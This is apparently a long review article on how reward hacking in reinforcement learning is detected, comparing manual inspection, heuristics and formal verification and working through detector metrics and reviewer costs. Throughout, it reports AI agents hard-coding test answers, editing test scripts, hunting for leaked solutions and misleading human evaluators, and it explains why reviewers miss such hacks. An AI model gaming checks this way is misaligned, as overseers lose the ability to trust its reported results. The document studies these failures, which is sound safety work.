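# Limits of manual inspection, heuristic methods and formal verification for detecting reward hacking in reinforcement learning

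## What is reward hacking, and what does it mean to detect it?

Reward hacking occurs when an artificial intelligence system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. It arises in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by scoring its many attempts at a task and adjusting it so that later attempts score higher. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite a boat-racing game in which the program spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Reward hacking is also called specification gaming or reward gaming. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

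### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which here is a neural network that takes the agent's current observation and outputs an action. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, recorded as a sequence of observations, actions and rewards. After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions from high-reward episodes more likely and actions from low-reward episodes less likely. The adjusted policy then produces the next batch. The designers' intentions affect this process only through the reward.

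That would be harmless if the reward measured exactly what the designers want, called the true objective. But the true objective is usually too difficult to measure or too vague to program, so designers train on a stand-in called the proxy reward.

For a language model, an episode is one transcript: the prompt, the model's reasoning and messages, and any commands it runs along with their results. The proxy reward often comes from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which response they would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. For mathematics and programming, developers can instead use an automatic checker, which compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A checker seems harder to fool than a network trained on human preferences,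 but Wang and colleagues point out that it tests only the final answer, not how the model reached it.

### An agent that hard-codes its tests

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a setting where this narrowness is easy to exploit. The researchers took 154 hard programming problems from a public benchmark and gave a coding agent a folder containing the problem statement, a blank solution file, a file of test cases, and a script that runs the solution on those cases. The agent can open, edit and run all four files. Without telling the agent, they also held back a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

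A simpler task than any of theirs is to write a program that takes a number *n* and returns the *n*th prime. The visible tests check that inputs of 5, 10 and 100 return 11, 29 and 541. A correct solution searches for primes and counts them. A hard-coded solution has three lines, each returning the expected output for one of those inputs. Both programs pass and receive a reward of 1, so training reinforces them equally. Only a hidden test can separate them. For an input of 50, the correct program returns 229 and the hard-coded one returns nothing.

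*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists this behaviour as "visible-test overfitting" and counts code that branches on inputs, file names or expected strings. How often agents do it depends heavily on the task. On 145 well-posed problems, Gabor and colleagues found hard-coded answers in 0.7% of submissions from OpenAI's Codex, 2.1% from Anthropic's Claude Code and none from Google's Gemini CLI. On nine problems whose tests reject some valid answers, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

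Those agents ran on 2025 models, and newer models still behave the same way. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models software problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for a ready-made answer in the project's revision history or elsewhere on the disk, mostly on the hardest problems. This is roughly what one would expect, because a shortcut adds the most reward when honest attempts seldom earn any.

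### The formal definition

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, meaning the total reward in an episode (with later rewards possibly counting for less), averaged over the episodes that $\pi$ would produce. Each reward function has its own $J$. Given an environment and a set of policies, a proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

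$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, some change of policy raises the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three rooms equally. Suppose the proxy reward counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy return rises from 0 to 1 while its true return falls from 2 to 1, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no switch between sets of rooms raises the proxy return while lowering the true return, even though the proxy omits the kitchen.

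The coding agent fits the same scheme. One policy might solve 60% of its problems correctly and fail the visible tests on the rest, while another hard-codes the visible tests' expected outputs for every problem. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return from 0.6 to 1 and lowers the true return from 0.6 to 0.

A proxy reward is hackable if a change of policy could raise it while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy is hackable if all possible policies are allowed, but they also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Detectors are needed to find out whether hacking occurs in a particular training run.

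### When a single episode counts as a hack

The formal definition compares policies. Someone who reads transcripts needs a definition that applies to one episode, and here researchers disagree.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses an outcome-based definition, under which a response is a hack if the checker accepts it and it is wrong. This definition is precise, but it also covers honest mistakes. A programmer's genuine attempt that passes the visible tests but fails on one unusual input is a hack by this standard, while Gabor and colleagues count the same case as a false alarm.

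Reward hacking can instead be defined by what the agent does. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts an episode as hacked if the agent opens the test file and special-cases its code to return the listed answers, but not if the agent merely reads the file. Act-based labels include episodes that outcome-based labels miss. In one *EvilGenie* episode, Gemini altered the test script although its solution was correct, and some of Claude Code's hard-coded submissions failed even the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues label all of these as reward hacking, but none qualifies under Moya and colleagues' definition, because either the answer was right or the checker rejected it.

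Some programs are hard to classify because they solve small inputs properly but return a fixed guess, such as 0, for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call these heuristic solutions and classify them as misaligned behaviour, a separate category from reward hacking. Claude Code hard-coded 2.1% of the well-posed problems and gave heuristic solutions to another 20.7%, so its hacking rate is about 2% or about 23% depending on whether heuristic solutions count as hacks. A detector's measured accuracy also depends on this choice, so figures from two studies with different labels are not directly comparable. The hard-coded prime program is a useful test case partly because it is a hack under either kind of definition.

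### Whether, which and when

People also use detectors for different purposes. The least demanding is to find out whether a training run contains any hacking. If a team tests its finished policy on new problems and it scores far below its training reward, the team has good reason to suspect hacking, even if it hasn't identified any episode where hacking occurred. That suspicion may be enough for the team to hold back the model.

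Repairing the training is harder, because the team must know which episodes are hacks to remove them or fix the tests they exploited. Moya and colleagues distinguish these two tasks as detection and identification. They note that a team can be certain that hacks exist without knowing which accepted responses are wrong.

Then there is the matter of when hacking began, which a team needs to know if it wants to return to an earlier, cleaner version of the policy. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled episodes are hacks:

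$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \geq 0.5\},$$

where $H_t$ is the share of hacked episodes at step $t$. The threshold is a convention. A run that settles at 40% hacking has no onset by this definition, though few developers would call it clean. Deng and colleagues found that the hacking rate before training does not fix the onset: in their coding runs a policy that hacked more at the start could take longer to reach the halfway mark, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different times. So a team cannot measure a policy once, before training, and read off a safe stopping point.

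Detection latency is the delay between the onset of reward hacking and the moment a detector flags it. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) lists it as one of the metrics for judging detectors. The measured latency depends on how onset is defined.

### Scoring a detector

Most published results are about identifying which episodes are hacks, and they use a few standard measures. Suppose the coding agent produces 100 episodes, 10 hard-coded and 90 honest, and a detector flags 17 of the 100.

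| | Hacks | Honest episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all episodes that are hacks, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of hacks that the detector flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest episodes that the detector flags, 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that are hacks, 8 out of 17, or about 47%.

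The last two are easy to confuse. This detector flags only one in ten honest episodes, but more than half of its alarms are false because honest episodes are so much more common than hacks. The same detector's precision changes with the base rate, and base rates vary widely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a test by the safety firm Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

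Many detectors output a score instead of a yes or no, and someone must choose the threshold above which an episode is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen honest episode, with ties counting half. The 100 episodes, 10 of them hacks, contain 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the hack has the higher score in 810 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.9. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and one that scores every hack above every honest episode has an AUROC of 1.

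A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a high false positive rate if its threshold is poorly chosen. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked language models to read transcripts and rate how likely each was to contain reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano reached an AUROC of 0.817, well above guessing, but at the common threshold of 0.5 it flagged 35% of the honest episodes.

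### Three methods and the costs that separate them

In manual inspection, a person reads the episode, including the agent's code and any recorded reasoning, and judges whether the agent did the task. Gabor and colleagues had people make the final decision, mostly on cases that an automatic method had already flagged.

A heuristic detector is a fixed rule or statistic that flags suspicious episodes without understanding the task. *TestJack* (2026) gives a simple rule for detecting hard-coding, which is to extract the numbers and strings from the agent's code and check whether they also appear in the tests. Someone then has to judge each match, because a shared 0 is usually a coincidence, while a shared 541 probably indicates hard-coding.

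In formal verification, a program called a solver tries to prove that the policy network satisfies a precisely written property (the specification) for every input in a stated range. If the property fails, the solver can return an input that violates it.

Shihab and colleagues list manual inspection, heuristic methods and formal verification as the existing approaches to detecting reward hacking, and criticize them for scaling poorly, producing false positives and requiring heavy computation. These three problems can serve as criteria for comparing any detector.

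Human labour is the hours people must spend as the number of episodes grows. Deng and colleagues recorded more than 19.3 million episodes over 325 training runs, or roughly 59,000 per run, using models that are tiny by current standards. At one minute per episode, a person would need about a thousand hours to read a single run. Anthropic, a large laboratory, instead has experts read hundreds of transcripts and uses models to assist with a much larger review, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

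A false alarm is an episode that a detector flags even though it contains no reward hacking. If a person has to check every flagged episode, a false positive rate of 10% in a run of 59,000 episodes, most of them without hacking, would mean reading several thousand transcripts unnecessarily. If the detector discards flagged episodes automatically, training loses good solutions.

Computation is the machine time a method needs to produce a result, and how fast that time grows with the size of the network, the length of an episode and the number of episodes. Matching numbers in a short program takes almost no time. A language model that reads transcripts must process every transcript, and a solver must account for every input in its range, including inputs that never occurred in training. Detection time can be compared with training time. The runs in *SimHack* took about 9,000 GPU hours in total,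 or about 28 each, so a detector that needed 30 GPU hours per run would use more GPU time than the training it was checking.

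## Where does the claim about the three methods come from, and do its sources support it?

The claim that manual inspection, heuristic methods and formal verification all fall short comes from two sentences in the related-work section of the 2025 study by Shihab and colleagues. In the first, they name the three approaches and cite one work for each. In the second, they write that the approaches suffer from "scalability issues, high false positive rates, or computational limitations", citing one more work but giving no figures.

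The word "or" leaves open which method has which fault. A reader will probably match the two lists in order, so that manual inspection scales badly, heuristics raise false alarms and formal verification needs too much computation. That reading is plausible, but Shihab and colleagues match them differently in their introduction, where they call both manual inspection and simple heuristics inadequate for the scale and complexity of modern systems and leave out formal verification. The complaint about scale is odd for heuristics, since running a fixed rule on one more episode takes almost no computation.

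Researchers often cite a paper in a related-work section as an example of a topic rather than as proof of a claim. Whether the four cited works support the claim therefore depends on what they did.

### The boat race

For heuristic methods, Shihab and colleagues cite *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. It is the original account of the boat-racing agent that later papers on reward hacking often discuss.

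Most people would take the goal of the game, CoastRunners, to be finishing the boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for testing reinforcement learning on racing games.

The trained agent could score highly without finishing the race. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its score was still 20% higher on average than human players achieved, and higher than a boat could earn by completing the course normally. Here the game's score is the proxy reward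 and finishing the race is the true objective.

In the post, Clark and Amodei discuss how to prevent such behaviour. They suggest training agents to imitate human players, adding human feedback, or using many similar games to learn what a racing game usually rewards. They think a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. They don't propose a heuristic for flagging suspicious episodes, so the post contains no data on false alarms.

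An unusually high score is weak evidence of reward hacking, because reinforcement learning agents often beat people at games legitimately. A better rule would compare the score with a second quantity, such as whether the boat finishes the race. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) tested this approach on replicated recordings of the boat. The detector compared the checkpoints collected with race completion and flagged the behaviour with a confidence of 0.89. This worked because the researchers had already specified that finishing was the true objective. The test also covered only one known hack, so it can't give a false positive rate, which would require legitimate races as well.

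### Cases that people noticed

The citation for manual inspection leads to another blog post, from the AI laboratory DeepMind. In it, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, discuss a collection of about 60 examples, the boat race among them. (Anyone looking for the post should ignore the author list that Shihab and colleagues give, which includes three people who did not write it and omits seven who did.)

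In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the blocks is fairly difficult, and the agent instead flipped the red one over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward. In another example, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

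The collection combines earlier lists with contributions from other researchers. Many of the cases probably came to light because someone saw strange behaviour in their own experiment and reported it. In one entry quoted in the online post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, for example, researchers had trained an agent inside a learned simulation of a game and noticed that it moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting a fireball. More submissions arrived after the list attracted attention, so its length depends partly on how many people had heard of it.

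This is manual inspection only in a loose sense. Krakovna and colleagues do not report how many episodes people watched, how long it took, or how many hacks they missed. A hack that nobody notices never enters the list, so the sixty examples show that people can catch reward hacking but can't be used to estimate how often they do. Shihab and colleagues seem to recognise this, since their introduction cites the same post as a source of anecdotal examples.

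One of the examples shows that human judgement can be unreliable. In a grasping task where the reward came from human feedback, the agent learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The evaluator watched this and still misjudged it, and more evaluators using the same camera might not have helped. This problem is different from poor scaling, and Shihab and colleagues do not mention it, though one case is weak evidence of how common it is.

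Krakovna and colleagues also give a reason to expect false alarms. They compare the flipped block with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Both solutions were unexpected, but only the flipped block was unwanted, and Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. A heuristic detector that flags unusual behaviour would flag both. This is the best argument in any of the four works for expecting heuristics to raise false alarms, although Shihab and colleagues cite the post for manual inspection. The argument still relies on two examples and gives no measured rate of false alarms.

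### Proofs about aircraft advice

The citation for formal verification fits better. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver and tested it on 45 neural networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

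The researchers wrote ten main properties that the advice should satisfy. Two of them require that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. The solver proved both properties for all 42 networks tested.

Some proofs were slow. One property took about 110 hours in total to prove on 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four others. Another took about 50 hours on a single network. Each network has only 300 hidden units, so these times are evidence that verification can take many hours even on small networks, at least with the 2017 solver.

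Katz and colleagues also report something close to a false alarm. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later decided this was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The inputs the solver found did violate the property, but the property was stricter than the designers needed. A different failure was a genuine defect, which simulations had also revealed and which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

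None of this tests for reward hacking, and the networks weren't trained on a reward. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains that the system originally chose its advice from an optimized table of scores, which was too large for existing aircraft electronics. Developers trained the networks to approximate that table. According to Katz and colleagues, this reduced the memory needed from over 2 gigabytes to under 3 megabytes. If the table had scored the wrong behaviour highly, an accurate network would have copied the error. The solver could have found the error only if someone had written a property that it violated.

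### Nine obstacles to real-world use

The remaining citation has to support all three faults. It is to Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, who ask why reinforcement learning had succeeded in simulations but spread slowly in practice. They list nine obstacles:

1. Agents may have to learn from fixed logs of an earlier controller's behaviour.
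2. Data from a real system are limited and often costly.
3. The possible states and actions may be numerous and continuous.
4. Agents must rarely or never violate safety constraints.
5. Agents may observe only part of the situation, and conditions may change.
6. The reward may be unspecified, combine several goals or need to account for risk.
7. Operators want to understand what the agent is doing.
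8. The agent must choose its actions in real time.
9. Sensors, controls and rewards may involve delays.

Detecting reward hacking is not among them. The sixth comes closest. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that when developers train an agent to optimize one metric, they often discover other metrics that they also need to maintain or improve. That is a fair description of how reward hacking comes to a developer's attention. Their advice is to report the parts of the reward separately instead of relying on a single total. If the reward has $K$ parts, and $r_j(s_i,a_i)$ is the amount of part $j$ earned in state $s_i$ with action $a_i$, the result for an episode of $T$ steps is a list of $K$ totals:

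$$J^{\text{multi}}(\pi) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{T} r_1(s_i,a_i),\ \ldots,\ \sum_{i=1}^{T} r_K(s_i,a_i)\right).$$

Separate totals for each part of the reward can show that an agent is neglecting one goal to maximize another. In CoastRunners, they would have shown this only if someone had already made finishing the race one of those parts. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also recommend counting violations of each safety constraint. A count of collisions might have drawn attention to the boat, but would not have identified the circling as the problem.

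Two other passages touch on the alleged faults. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that safety violations will probably be very rare in a system's logs. Rarity makes violations laborious to find by reading and lowers a detector's precision, but the passage concerns safety violations in general and includes no measurements. They also note that a controller must act within milliseconds in some systems and minutes in others. This computational limit applies to the agent while it is operating, so it does not constrain a solver that checks a network before deployment.

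The paper also could not have assessed the three cited examples together, because it appeared a year before the post by Krakovna and colleagues. It cites neither OpenAI's post nor the work of Katz and colleagues.

### Which faults need other evidence

The table lists the measurements that each work reports for a method of detection or verification. An empty cell means that it reports none.

| Work | Cited for | Human labour | False alarms | Computation |
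|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues | Manual inspection | | | |
| OpenAI | Heuristic methods | | | |
| Katz and colleagues | Formal verification | | One property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable | About 110 hours to prove one property on 41 networks; five timeouts across ten properties |
| Dulac-Arnold and colleagues | The faults of all three | | | |

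None of the four sources measures how well any method detects reward hacking. They partly support the claim about the computation formal verification needs, because proving a property of a network takes machine time whatever the property. But the running times come from small networks with five inputs, and a property that rules out reward hacking might be harder or easier to prove than one about aircraft advice. The claims that manual inspection scales badly and that heuristics raise many false alarms need evidence from other sources.

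The claims may well be true, and Shihab and colleagues' own experiments offer some support. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes, or about 14%, and the researchers left the rest unlabelled because of what they call the prohibitive cost of expert annotation. This is a real example of limited human labour restricting manual inspection, but they don't give the hours or the price, so the cost of labelling the rest can't be calculated. They also tested a simple heuristic, a threshold rule, which had a precision of only 42%.

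### The list changes in 2026

In 2026, the same three researchers published an expanded version of the study in a volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The new version reuses the earlier detection results and adds experiments on language models. In it, Akter and colleagues name a different set of existing approaches: manual inspection, correlation tracking and KL regularization.

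Correlation tracking compares the proxy's scores with human scores during training, and raises an alarm when the two stop rising and falling together. KL regularization penalizes a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Akter and colleagues also change the list of faults. They now write that existing approaches scale poorly, lack a principled way to tell real improvement from gaming, or mostly analyse results afterwards instead of detecting problems during training. Only the complaint about scale is unchanged. The second complaint is related to false alarms, but it concerns the reasoning behind a method, not its error rate. They no longer list computation as a fault of detection methods, although they do raise it against methods for reducing reward hacking. They cite no source for the new list.

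Akter and colleagues drop most of the old citations or use them for other claims. They omit the aircraft study along with formal verification, and cite Dulac-Arnold and colleagues only on concept drift, meaning changes over time in the conditions that a deployed system faces. They correctly cite OpenAI's post as the source of the boat race, and still cite Krakovna and colleagues for manual inspection.

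KL regularization is meant to prevent a model from exploiting the reward, but Akter and colleagues score it as a detector without explaining how they turn a training penalty into a decision to flag an output. On 1,200 examples labelled by people, they report a precision of 64% and a recall of 66% for KL regularization, and 68% and 71% for correlation tracking. The correlation tracking figures are identical to the ones they give for their full system with its main test removed. That reduced system also includes a check on the model's reasoning, so the figures may not describe correlation tracking alone.

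The revision therefore gives some evidence about false alarms for methods that were not on the original list. It has no comparable score for manual inspection, because Akter and colleagues used human raters' labels to judge the other methods.

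## How much reward hacking can people catch by reading what an agent does?

Manual inspection starts from a record of what the agent did. This may be a video for an agent in a game, and is usually the transcript plus the files it changed for a coding agent. Research teams often give reviewers written guidelines, because two people who disagree about whether editing an unused test counts as hacking will label the same episode differently.

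### What a reviewer needs to see

Sometimes the final code is enough to reveal a hack. A reviewer who compares the hard-coded prime program with its tests would see that it returns three fixed answers instead of searching. Other hacks are spread across a whole episode. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes machine-learning tasks in which the researchers planted optional shortcuts. In one task, model judges agreed on 41 cases of hacking, and all 41 verdicts relied on the course of the run, not on anything directly visible in the code. Hacking in these tasks was associated with repeatedly keeping whichever experiment had the best visible score. Doing that once is ordinary practice, so a reviewer might have to read many such choices before seeing a problem.

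Even a full transcript may not be enough to tell whether an agent hacked its reward. Suppose an agent edits a test file. If the grading program uses its own clean copy of the tests, the edit has no effect on the reward, and the transcript may not show which copy the program uses. According to *BenchShield* (2026), labeling a run correctly may also require the grader's source code, a record of the outcome and the files that set up the task. In the paper's test, a language model given only the task description, the transcript and the outcome missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than chance. A person might do better, but would lack the same information.

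Reviewers can also look at the wrong evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as a sign that it was correct. Passing tests can't reveal hard-coding, because hard-coded answers are written to pass those tests.

### Agreement between reviewers

Researchers usually check human labels by having two or more people label the same episodes independently. The simplest measure is the share of episodes on which they agree, but that share can be high by chance when hacks are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

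$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of the same 100 episodes, with only 5 in common. They agree on 90 episodes: 5 that both flag and 85 that neither flags. By chance they would agree on $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 82\%$, so kappa is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.44. Despite agreeing on 90% of all episodes, they agree on only a third of the 15 that at least one of them flags.

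Shihab and colleagues had three experts label 2,156 episodes and report a kappa of 0.847 for the experts' agreement. The experts found hacking in 21.3% of the episodes. If each expert used the label about that often, this kappa means that any two of them agreed on roughly 95% of episodes and disagreed on about 110. Shihab and colleagues do not explain how they settled the disagreements, or how they applied a statistic designed for two people to three.

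How well annotators agree depends on what they are judging. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two annotators labelled 120 items. For some, they decided whether a response was a hack, and for others, whether a prompt or a model's reasoning openly described one. They agreed on 93% of the items, with a kappa of 0.85, but kappa was only 0.33 and 0.44 for the reasoning of trained models in two of the settings. Each of those two figures comes from just 15 items, so they are rough. Still, it isn't surprising that people disagree more about whether reasoning openly describes a hack than about what a program does.

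Agreement can be much worse when the task is vague and the annotators are not specialists. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which is about persuasion and deception between AI agents, not reward hacking, had crowd workers rate conversations using a two-part form. On the 53 transcripts that two people rated, they agreed 68% of the time on one part (kappa 0.27) and 76% on the other (kappa 0.14).

None of these figures measures accuracy, because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, as any two people watching the hovering robot hand might have been.

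### The cost of reading

Suppose that reading an episode takes ten minutes. A million episodes then take

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 10}{60} \approx 167{,}000 \text{ hours},$$

or about 83 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. Ten minutes is not a pessimistic assumption for language-model agents. The crowd workers in *Inter-Agent Influence* needed 10 to 40 minutes per transcript, depending on its length, and at 40 minutes the total is about 333 person-years.

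Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Those workers earned at least the UK living wage of £12.71 an hour. At that rate, 167,000 hours would cost about £2.1 million, which a large laboratory could afford. But it would need people who can read code, and they cost more. Unless hundreds of them worked at once, the labels would arrive long after the training run had finished.

A small research team reaches the limit far sooner. If three experts each spent ten minutes on every episode, the 2,156 episodes that Shihab and colleagues labelled would have taken about 1,100 hours, and the 13,091 they left unlabelled would have taken another 6,500. They counted an unlabelled episode as hacked if at least three of their six automatic detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular, because the detectors would be tested against their own output, and they use only the experts' labels to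 measure accuracy.

Someone who only wants to know whether a training run contains any hacking can read a random sample. If a share $p$ of episodes are hacks, the chance that $n$ random episodes include at least one is $1 - (1-p)^n$. Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Share of episodes that are hacks | Episodes to read for a 95% chance of including one | Hours at ten minutes each |
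|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 499 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4,993 |

A reviewer needs to read about 300 random episodes to find a hack that occurs once in a hundred, whether the training run has 50,000 episodes or a billion. Manual inspection therefore scales well for common hacks, at least if the aim is only to learn that they exist, but badly for rare ones. If sampled at random, the hundreds of transcripts that Anthropic's experts read would probably reveal a hack that occurs in 1% of episodes, but 300 transcripts have only a 3% chance of including one that occurs once in 10,000.

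Anyone who relies on reading to find every hacked episode and remove it from training must read all the episodes, because a sample does not show which of the others were hacked. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Tracing a hack back through earlier saved versions of the policy takes more reading, unless software does the tracing.

Reviewers can reduce the work by choosing what to read. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, built the MALT dataset from 10,919 agent transcripts, of which its staff and contractors reviewed 2,690. To find hacks, they looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used models to classify some transcripts. A person then checked every hack before it entered the dataset. Gabor and colleagues similarly had people decide mainly on flagged cases.

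The search found 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking. Finding that many in a random sample could have taken far longer if hacks were rare, but the search could easily miss a hack with an ordinary score and none of the search terms. METR estimates that 6% (about 490) of the 8,229 transcripts it presumed harmless without review are mislabeled. It also warns against using the dataset to estimate how common hacking is, because of how it selected the transcripts.

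### Wrong answers that people accept

The sampling calculation assumes that a reviewer recognises a hack on reading it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how often people accept wrong answers from a language model, and whether training on a stand-in for human approval makes this worse. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

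For the programming task, the researchers recruited ten computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. Each student had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests. For the question-answering task, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question. They saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. In each task, the researchers used 250 questions to compare the model before and after training. The evaluators did not know which version they were judging, never saw the same question twice, and earned more money for correct judgements.

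Wen and colleagues designed the reward for programming to imitate the evaluators. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so during training a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. For question answering, they used two versions of a reward network, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general human preferences between chatbot responses.

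| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After | All judgements in error, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

Wen and colleagues call an accepted wrong answer a false positive, but in hack detection it is a miss. The share of wrong programs that evaluators caught (their recall) fell from about 70% to 52%. With the task-specific reward, evaluators chose the wrong answer on more than half of the questions, which is worse than guessing. Training barely improved the models' accuracy.

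The evaluators checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the untrained model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. The trained model also wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the model had learned to pass.

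Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and attribute much of the effect to serious bugs. In the question-answering task, the software cut each story to a fraction of its length before the model saw it, and the reward network did not see the story at all. The model often could not work out the right answer, so it could raise its reward only by sounding right. When they fixed these problems for the general reward, accuracy rose along with the reward. Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that people short of time can't check long texts either.

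The critics found that the software cut off about 30% of the programming problems too, but they did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. Their objection casts strong doubt on the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It casts less doubt on the error rates, since the evaluators did accept those answers. Even before the reward training, people who could run the code for ten minutes accepted about 30% of wrong programs. Many of those programs probably contained ordinary bugs, which are harder to spot than a list of fixed answers. The models were also small ones from 2023, so the rates for current systems could be higher or lower.

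Reviewers who miss some hacks have to read more episodes to find one. If a reviewer recognises 70% of hacks, finding one that occurs once in 10,000 episodes takes about 43,000 random episodes instead of 30,000. Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two people who each miss 30% of hacks independently would both miss only 9%. But if a program passes the simple tests most people write, both reviewers will probably miss the hack.

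### Reviewers of coding agents

More recent studies of coding agents provide better evidence about human reviewers, though few were designed to measure their accuracy. For *hacktrace* (2026), an annotator from outside the research team labelled 305 transcripts without seeing the existing labels, which came from fixed rules and a model judge. The annotator used a language model to help read the code but made every final decision. The two sets of labels agreed on 97.0% of transcripts, with a kappa of 0.94.

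In two of the nine disagreements, the existing label was wrong because the program always printed the same output, but that output was correct for every input. Five were edits to the test file that the annotator did not count as shortcuts, and two were borderline cases of treating a visible input specially. So no hack clearly fooled the annotator in these nine cases, and most of the disagreement was about what counts as a hack. However, the hacks were fairly obvious, and a hack that both the annotator and the existing labels missed would count as agreement.

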